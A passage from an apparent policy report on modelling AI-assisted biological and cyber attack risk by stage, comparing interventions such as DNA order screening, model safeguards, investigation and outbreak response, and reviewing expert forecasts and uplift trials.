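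To save experts' time, they also don't estimate AI's effect on stages in their cyber models that already have a success rate above 85%. This is a sensible shortcut for one stage, because guaranteeing success there would raise the product by less than 18%. But guaranteeing success at four such stages could nearly double it. Help with an easy stage may also matter later in the attack. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that if a model treats early steps as certain to succeed, any benefit from better preparation has to be counted as a higher chance of success at later steps.

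So far, the method has worked better for cybercrime than for biology. When Anterola and colleagues applied it to biology, they set out a chain but concluded that there was too little evidence to calculate a threshold. For cyberattacks, they estimated that publicly available AI could cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. That figure is proportional to their estimate of existing cybercrime losses, which they put at $500 billion but which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly $14 billion to $136 billion.

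### Are the numbers worth having?

The main objection to these models is that they turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. Multiplying the estimates can also compound their errors, so if each of four stage estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but experts who have read the same papers may all be wrong in the same direction.

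Dividing an attack into many stages can also bias the risk estimate downwards. Someone who gives each of ten stages a 70% chance has implied an overall chance below 3%, which they may not believe. Righetti warned reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and also asked for a direct estimate of the final risk. The graders for Gupta and colleagues judged the whole plan as well as its stages. If the direct estimate differs widely from the one implied by the stages, at least one of them needs rechecking.

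Agreement between experts can also be misleading. Barrett and colleagues worry that reviewers who see a finished model will adjust their estimates towards it, and Righetti's reviewers had read the draft estimates. A larger survey by Williams and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem because its participants had not seen Righetti's figures. In the closest comparison Righetti could find, participants put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to about 2%. Those figures also cover laboratory accidents, but the proportional rise is almost the same as in Righetti's estimates.

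*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that nobody can list all the disasters advanced AI might cause, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are unknown. It proposes having some teams write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost, and repeating both steps regularly. The objection is weaker against Righetti's model, which covers one clearly defined kind of event, but it is a good reason not to treat 1.0% as the chance of any AI-assisted biological attack.

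Defenders of the numbers reply that decision-makers have to estimate the risk anyway, and that a number is easier to challenge than a word such as "significant". To test whether an expert would challenge one, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities in a cyber model, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. But the test involved one person in a field with plenty of data, so it does not prove that biosecurity experts would do as well.

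Numerical estimates also show where people disagree. Righetti's reviewers sometimes gave ranges that did not overlap, which would have been hidden if they had all simply called the risk "low but serious". Their uncertainty grew with each step, from roughly a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing assumptions than as forecasts. For example, recalculating with a different R shows how much the result depends on people's willingness to attack, even if nobody knows the true rate.

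The final probability is almost impossible to check against events. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind would be 98.5% if the yearly risk were 0.15%, and about 90% if it were 1.0%, so a quiet decade would barely help to tell the two apart. Some of the parameters are easier to check. A large enough trial could test Righetti's estimate of L directly, and Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions before cyber uplift trials to find out how good their models are. No comparable test exists for R, and trials can test O only in part.

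## Where would intervention do the most good?

Governments, AI developers and laboratory suppliers could intervene at almost any stage of an attack, and most published proposals recommend intervening at several. Of these stages, the supply of made-to-order DNA has the strongest published case for intervention, although much of that case is expert judgement.

Four questions help to compare possible intervention points:

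- How much would a control there lower the overall risk?
- Can an attacker go round it?
- What does it cost legitimate users?
- Does it still work if the attacker's AI system has no safeguards?

When the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances at each stage, defenders don't have to intervene at the hardest stage or the one where AI helps most, because halving the chance at any stage halves the total. In the earlier four-stage example, cutting stage A from 50% to 25% reduces the overall chance from 1% to 0.5%, and so does cutting stage B from 10% to 5%. If a model doubles the chance of success at one stage, a control that halves the chance at another brings the overall risk back to where it was.

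The second question is whether attackers would respond to a control by switching to another route. Any public answer has to stay general, because a detailed one would be a guide for attackers. A control is generally harder to avoid if most routes to an attack depend on what it controls.

### CSET's map of policies

The fullest public account of where policies could intervene is a toolkit that Batalis wrote in December 2024 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers a deliberate attack from the first idea to the spread of disease and lists policies for stages along the way.

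At the start, the aim is to deter people, who may not begin if they expect to fail or be caught. Model safeguards apply while the attacker does research, checks on buyers when the attacker needs materials, and checks on customers of laboratory services during production. Once someone has a finished agent, the main remaining safeguard is for intelligence agencies and police to discover the plan and intervene. After a release, public health agencies handle the response.

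Batalis lists nine policy options for AI models, from teaching developers about biosecurity to monitoring how people use their products, but only two for law enforcement: a national intelligence manager for biological threats and better sharing of intelligence between agencies. This resembles the imbalance in evaluations, but Batalis collected suggestions other experts had already made, so it may only reflect what those experts work on.

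The map also puts an attacker's logistics research in the same planning step as scientific research, and has no separate place for controls on operational advice.

Batalis maps laboratory accidents alongside attacks, which helps in judging whether a policy's benefits justify the burden on scientists. Some policies, such as safety conditions on research grants, are mainly meant to prevent accidents. They may be well worth having, but a government that adopted them to stop terrorists would burden scientists and probably not prevent attacks.

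### RAND's nine defences

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, August 2026) reports on nine proposed measures against AI-assisted attacks, and *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, October 2026) describes nine layered defences. Both articles cover the same RAND report, whose lead author is Steph Guerra, so they describe one proposal rather than two.

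The nine measures fall into four groups: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse, and deterring attackers. They largely overlap with Batalis's toolkit. RAND's main addition is to ask which controls would stop which attackers. RAND describes six types of attacker, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences are close to America's.

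Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state, which other countries have to deter instead. Some ideological groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. How much a control lowers the risk therefore depends on who the attacker is. A government worried mainly about untrained individuals should choose different controls from one worried about a rival's weapons programme.

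RAND's report covers only events at least ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic and concentrates on preventing a release, so it is a poor guide to smaller attacks, the only kind so far. Its scope may also explain why it treats public health mainly as a deterrent. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building layers of defense before AI-enabled weapons are demonstrably effective. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also connects deterrence with a country's ability to withstand an attack. The case for deterrence is sound for attackers who care whether they succeed on a huge scale, but weaker for someone who would be satisfied with causing panic.

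How much several controls achieve together depends on whether they stop the same attackers. Suppose two controls each stop 80% of attackers. If they work independently, 4% get past both. If both stop the same 80%, the second adds nothing and 20% get through. Careful attackers are probably better at getting past every control, so the share who get through is likely to be between 4% and 20%. This is a reason to combine different kinds of control, such as a check on purchases and a police investigation, before adding a second control of the same kind.

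### When to act

A control can also come too early or too late. RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) proposes an "if-then" framework for software built specifically for biology. It identifies hazardous capabilities these tools might acquire, sets risk thresholds for them, and links each capability to policy responses, including preparations to make before a tool crosses the threshold. According to the report, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way.

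Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also calls for clear triggers for action, in addition to voluntary safeguards.

Triggered restrictions appeal to legitimate users because they begin only when there is a specific reason for them. However, someone has to measure the capability accurately and in time, so a test that takes a year is no use if the tool improves in three months.

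RAND's framework also covers only biological tools, so its triggers concern scientific capabilities. A similar rule could in principle cover operational help, so that if planning studies found material uplift in concealment, the developer would have to take specified steps. Amazon did something like this when it found material uplift in radiology, changed the model and tested it again. But developers would first need to measure uplift at each operational stage, and they rarely publish such measurements.

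### What each control is for

The table compares the main kinds of control and the burden each places on innocent people. Its judgements are approximate.

| Control | Where it acts | Purpose | Works if the AI system has no safeguards? | Main cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Planning, mainly of laboratory stages | Limit dangerous help and notice misuse | No | Refused questions and restricted tools |
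| Controls on materials and DNA orders | Acquisition | Check the buyer and the order | Yes | Checks, delays and higher prices |
| Reporting and investigation | Any stage before release | Find suspicious conduct and stop it | Yes | Loss of privacy, wrongful suspicion |
| Outbreak detection | After release | Find a disease early | Yes | Mostly public money |
| Medical response | After release | Reduce illness and death | Yes | Mostly public money |

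**Model safeguards** are the only control here whose effect depends on which AI system the attacker chooses. They are the most direct response to uplift because they act on the help itself. Batalis cites early evidence from a planning exercise that safeguards add to the time and effort an attacker needs. That matters if, as Righetti assumes, many would-be attackers give up as the required effort grows.

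Safeguards can also produce information for investigators. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users asked Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that monitoring can reveal planning that would otherwise have left no trace outside someone's computer. We can't tell from them how many similar users went unnoticed, or how many of these users meant any harm.

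Restricting access to biological tools can seriously hinder scientists because, as Batalis points out, the abilities that make a tool useful are the same ones someone could misuse. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Owens reports that Anthropic does not make this kind of research ability generally available in its most capable model. That is probably the right decision, though it also shuts out some people who are trying to cure diseases.

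EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that developers can't restrict access sensibly until security experts explain which threats they should worry about. Until then, it is unclear which tools need restrictions or who should manage those restrictions. Guerra, quoted by Owens, suggests tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists still use the data that is easiest to misuse. This reduces the burden on scientists without removing it, since someone has to decide who counts as legitimate. Batalis notes that start-ups and small foreign institutions may find it harder to prove their legitimacy.

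**Controls on materials and DNA orders** are meant to establish who is buying and whether the purchase makes sense. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best control point currently available. IFP and its partners compared it with more than 200 alternatives, including ordinary laboratory equipment, and chose it for three reasons. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA. A DNA order shows both who the customer is and what they are buying, whereas an order for a pipette reveals very little. Only about 200 suppliers worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and most of them are in a few countries.

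The costs look manageable. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. It also cites a British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. This implies an annual cost of about £60 million and a benefit of about £210 million. Screening would therefore still break even if the true benefit were 3.5 times smaller. That margin would be comfortable for most policies, but estimates of pandemic risk can easily be wrong by more than that.

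Screening can also deter attackers. IFP compares it to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried the device. IFP's target for DNA screening is much higher, at over 80% of suppliers. The comparison is a useful illustration, but a committed terrorist may accept a far greater risk of arrest than a car thief, who loses only an evening's income by giving up.

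In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require all DNA suppliers with American customers to screen orders and add audits and adversarial testing.

**Reporting and investigation** connect the other controls. A supplier who refuses a suspicious order prevents one purchase, but the customer can still carry on. Recommendations from the Belfer Center would require suppliers to report customers who fail a legitimacy check, which would give investigators a lead. RAND's nine defences include pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because a pattern may be visible only when the signs are combined.

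False alarms make screening difficult, especially in large groups. A check that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 1,000 innocent people among a million chatbot users, but about ten among 10,000 DNA customers, which is few enough to investigate properly. Two independent checks with that error rate would both flag only one innocent person in a million.

In practice the checks aren't independent, because a virologist who studies dangerous viruses will ask unusual questions and place unusual orders for the same good reason. Pooling will work well only if it includes information about who has such a reason. Pooling also means that companies share customers' records with the government, a loss of privacy that no estimate in pounds or dollars includes.

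**Outbreak detection and medical response** are meant to limit the harm once an agent has been released. Early detection gives health services more time, and diagnostic tests, medicines and vaccines reduce the number of people who fall ill or die. Scientists can also try to trace the source, which may help catch the attacker and deter others. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in all of these, along with model safeguards.

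Public health systems have an advantage over the other controls because, as Batalis points out, they respond to an outbreak whether it began with an attack, an accident or nature. Most of the money for them would be well spent even if nobody ever attempted a biological attack.

### Laboratory or operational stages?

The case for concentrating on the laboratory stages is that they depend on specific information and materials that can be controlled. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a model can refuse to give it without affecting most of its users. Sellers of materials can check their customers. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, names model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points. Both mainly affect laboratory work. Governments can also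 build on existing rules, which Peppin and colleagues describe as largely concerned with laboratories, materials and techniques.

Controls at these stages also stop an attack before there is anything to release. If defenders make a mistake here, they may still be able to stop the attack at a later stage, which may not be possible after a mistake just before release.

Operational knowledge is much harder to restrict. People often ask chatbots about travel, public events, deliveries and privacy, nearly always for ordinary reasons. A model that refused such questions would fail festival organisers, journalists and people hiding from a violent ex-partner. The knowledge is also general enough that many attackers would already have it, so refusals might prevent very little.

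However, this is an argument only against refusing operational questions, not against intervening at the operational stages, where an attacker has to do things that other people can see. As Smith and colleagues found, meetings, purchases and journeys leave traces, and conspiracy laws allow police to act on them before the main crime.

Later controls also work against attackers who used no AI. Suppose 40 out of 100 attackers depend on an AI system. Model safeguards that stop half of those 40 stop 20 attackers, while a later control that stops 30% of all attackers stops 30. If 80 of the 100 depended on AI, the safeguards would stop 40, compared with 30 for the later control. The case for model safeguards gets stronger as more attackers rely on AI, provided those attackers use systems with safeguards.

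The main objection to relying on the latest-stage controls is that they take too long to deploy. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though that rollout was the fastest in history. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine defences would take more than four years to build. IFP therefore wants DNA screening to buy time for medical defences. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, similarly put "delay" first in a list of four layers, before detecting, withstanding and combating an outbreak.

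On balance, it makes sense to restrict help at the laboratory stages and monitor users' behavior at the operational ones. AI developers could refuse detailed help with dangerous biology, continue to answer ordinary questions about logistics, and look more closely when the same person asks about both, because the logistics questions are then no longer general. Refusing operational questions asked on their own would annoy many people, and nobody has measured the benefit.

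### What measurement by stage would add

With results for each stage, a developer could decide where safeguards do enough good to justify restricting users. If a model gives large uplift in diagnosing failed experiments and none in planning journeys, strict filters on travel questions restrict users without reducing the risk. If the results are reversed, a developer that filters only virology misses the stage where the model helps an attacker. Developers currently have to guess, because most published results cover one stage or combine them all.

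Researchers could also measure how well safeguards work. Suppose 20% of people complete a harmless test task with only the internet, 40% with an unrestricted model, and 25% with the same model after safeguards are added. The safeguards have removed 15 of the 20 percentage points of uplift, or three quarters. They could also give legitimate scientists ordinary work and count how often the safeguards get in the way.

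Most recommendations in this field rest on expert judgement. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) arranged proposed measures by the steps in creating a biological threat, ranked them by projected feasibility and impact, and chose seven priorities, including biosurveillance and better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. In *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues report on a workshop that produced a portfolio of measures and identified their trade-offs. Batalis's toolkit and RAND's nine defences are also proposals based on reasoning. IFP's 80% target comes from a model of how attackers might behave.

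The best-known estimate of what safeguards would achieve is also a forecast. It comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute survey by Williams and colleagues that Righetti used as a comparison. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Adding stronger model safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers brought that estimate back down to 0.4%, so the two measures together would remove almost nine tenths of the increase.

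This is encouraging, but the safeguards in the scenario require the most advanced models to be closed, so that nobody can download and alter them. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of safeguards that cover all the leading models. The 0.4% is also for both measures combined, so a government that can afford only one can't rely on it.

There are fewer measured effects, and they are narrower in scope. The study of customer checks measured their cost and accuracy, and the LoJack figures cover actual car thefts. Neither shows how many biological attacks a control would prevent, and probably no study could, because so few attacks are on record.

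There is some evidence that experts change their minds when they see a measurement. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks; the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them.

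Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 didn't change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. The forecasters roughly doubled their estimate of the risk when asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made success five times as likely. They evidently thought that much of the danger comes from accidents, from trained people or from stages the trial didn't test.

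The specialists badly misjudged the laboratory work in the trial, even though researchers have studied that part of an attack more than any other. Nobody has run a similar check on experts' beliefs about target selection, concealment or evasion. Those beliefs now influence which questions chatbots refuse and which controls governments pay for, so they would be a good subject for the next trial.
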